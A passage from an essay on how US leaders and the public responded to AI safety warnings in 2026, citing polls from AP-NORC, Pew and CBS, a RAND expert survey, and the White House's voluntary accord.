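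President Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and calling the companies' concerns "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). David Sacks argued that companies worried about their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. A single company could do so, but his argument does not address the signatories' point that each company fears losing ground to the others. Congressional leaders told reporters that something should be done, though Garekar found no firm plans. The White House followed with a voluntary accord, and Washington and Beijing agreed to set up their incident channel.

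Voters were not the main obstacle. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported a late-September poll of 2,140 Americans by the AP-NORC Center, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both parties thought it was too fast, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center early in the year, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

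The summer's incidents seem to have changed these views very little. In February, 63% had already called the pace too quick, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls are not exactly comparable, but a one-point difference is well within the margin of error. If warnings work by alarming the public, these worked on few people who were calm before. They may still have made worried people care more, which the question about pace would not measure.

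CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. So a president who ordered a halt would be asking people to make large sacrifices on the word of officials many of them distrust.

In early 2025, RAND researchers questioned 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy in three rounds. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* concluded from their answers that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term, and the specialists became more sceptical with each round.

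The events of 2026 therefore suggest that governments will restrict a particular model before it does serious harm and will set up reporting rules and hotlines, but they have not been willing to stop AI development in response to warnings alone. None of the year's AI incidents described here killed anyone, so they don't show what governments would do after a fatal one.
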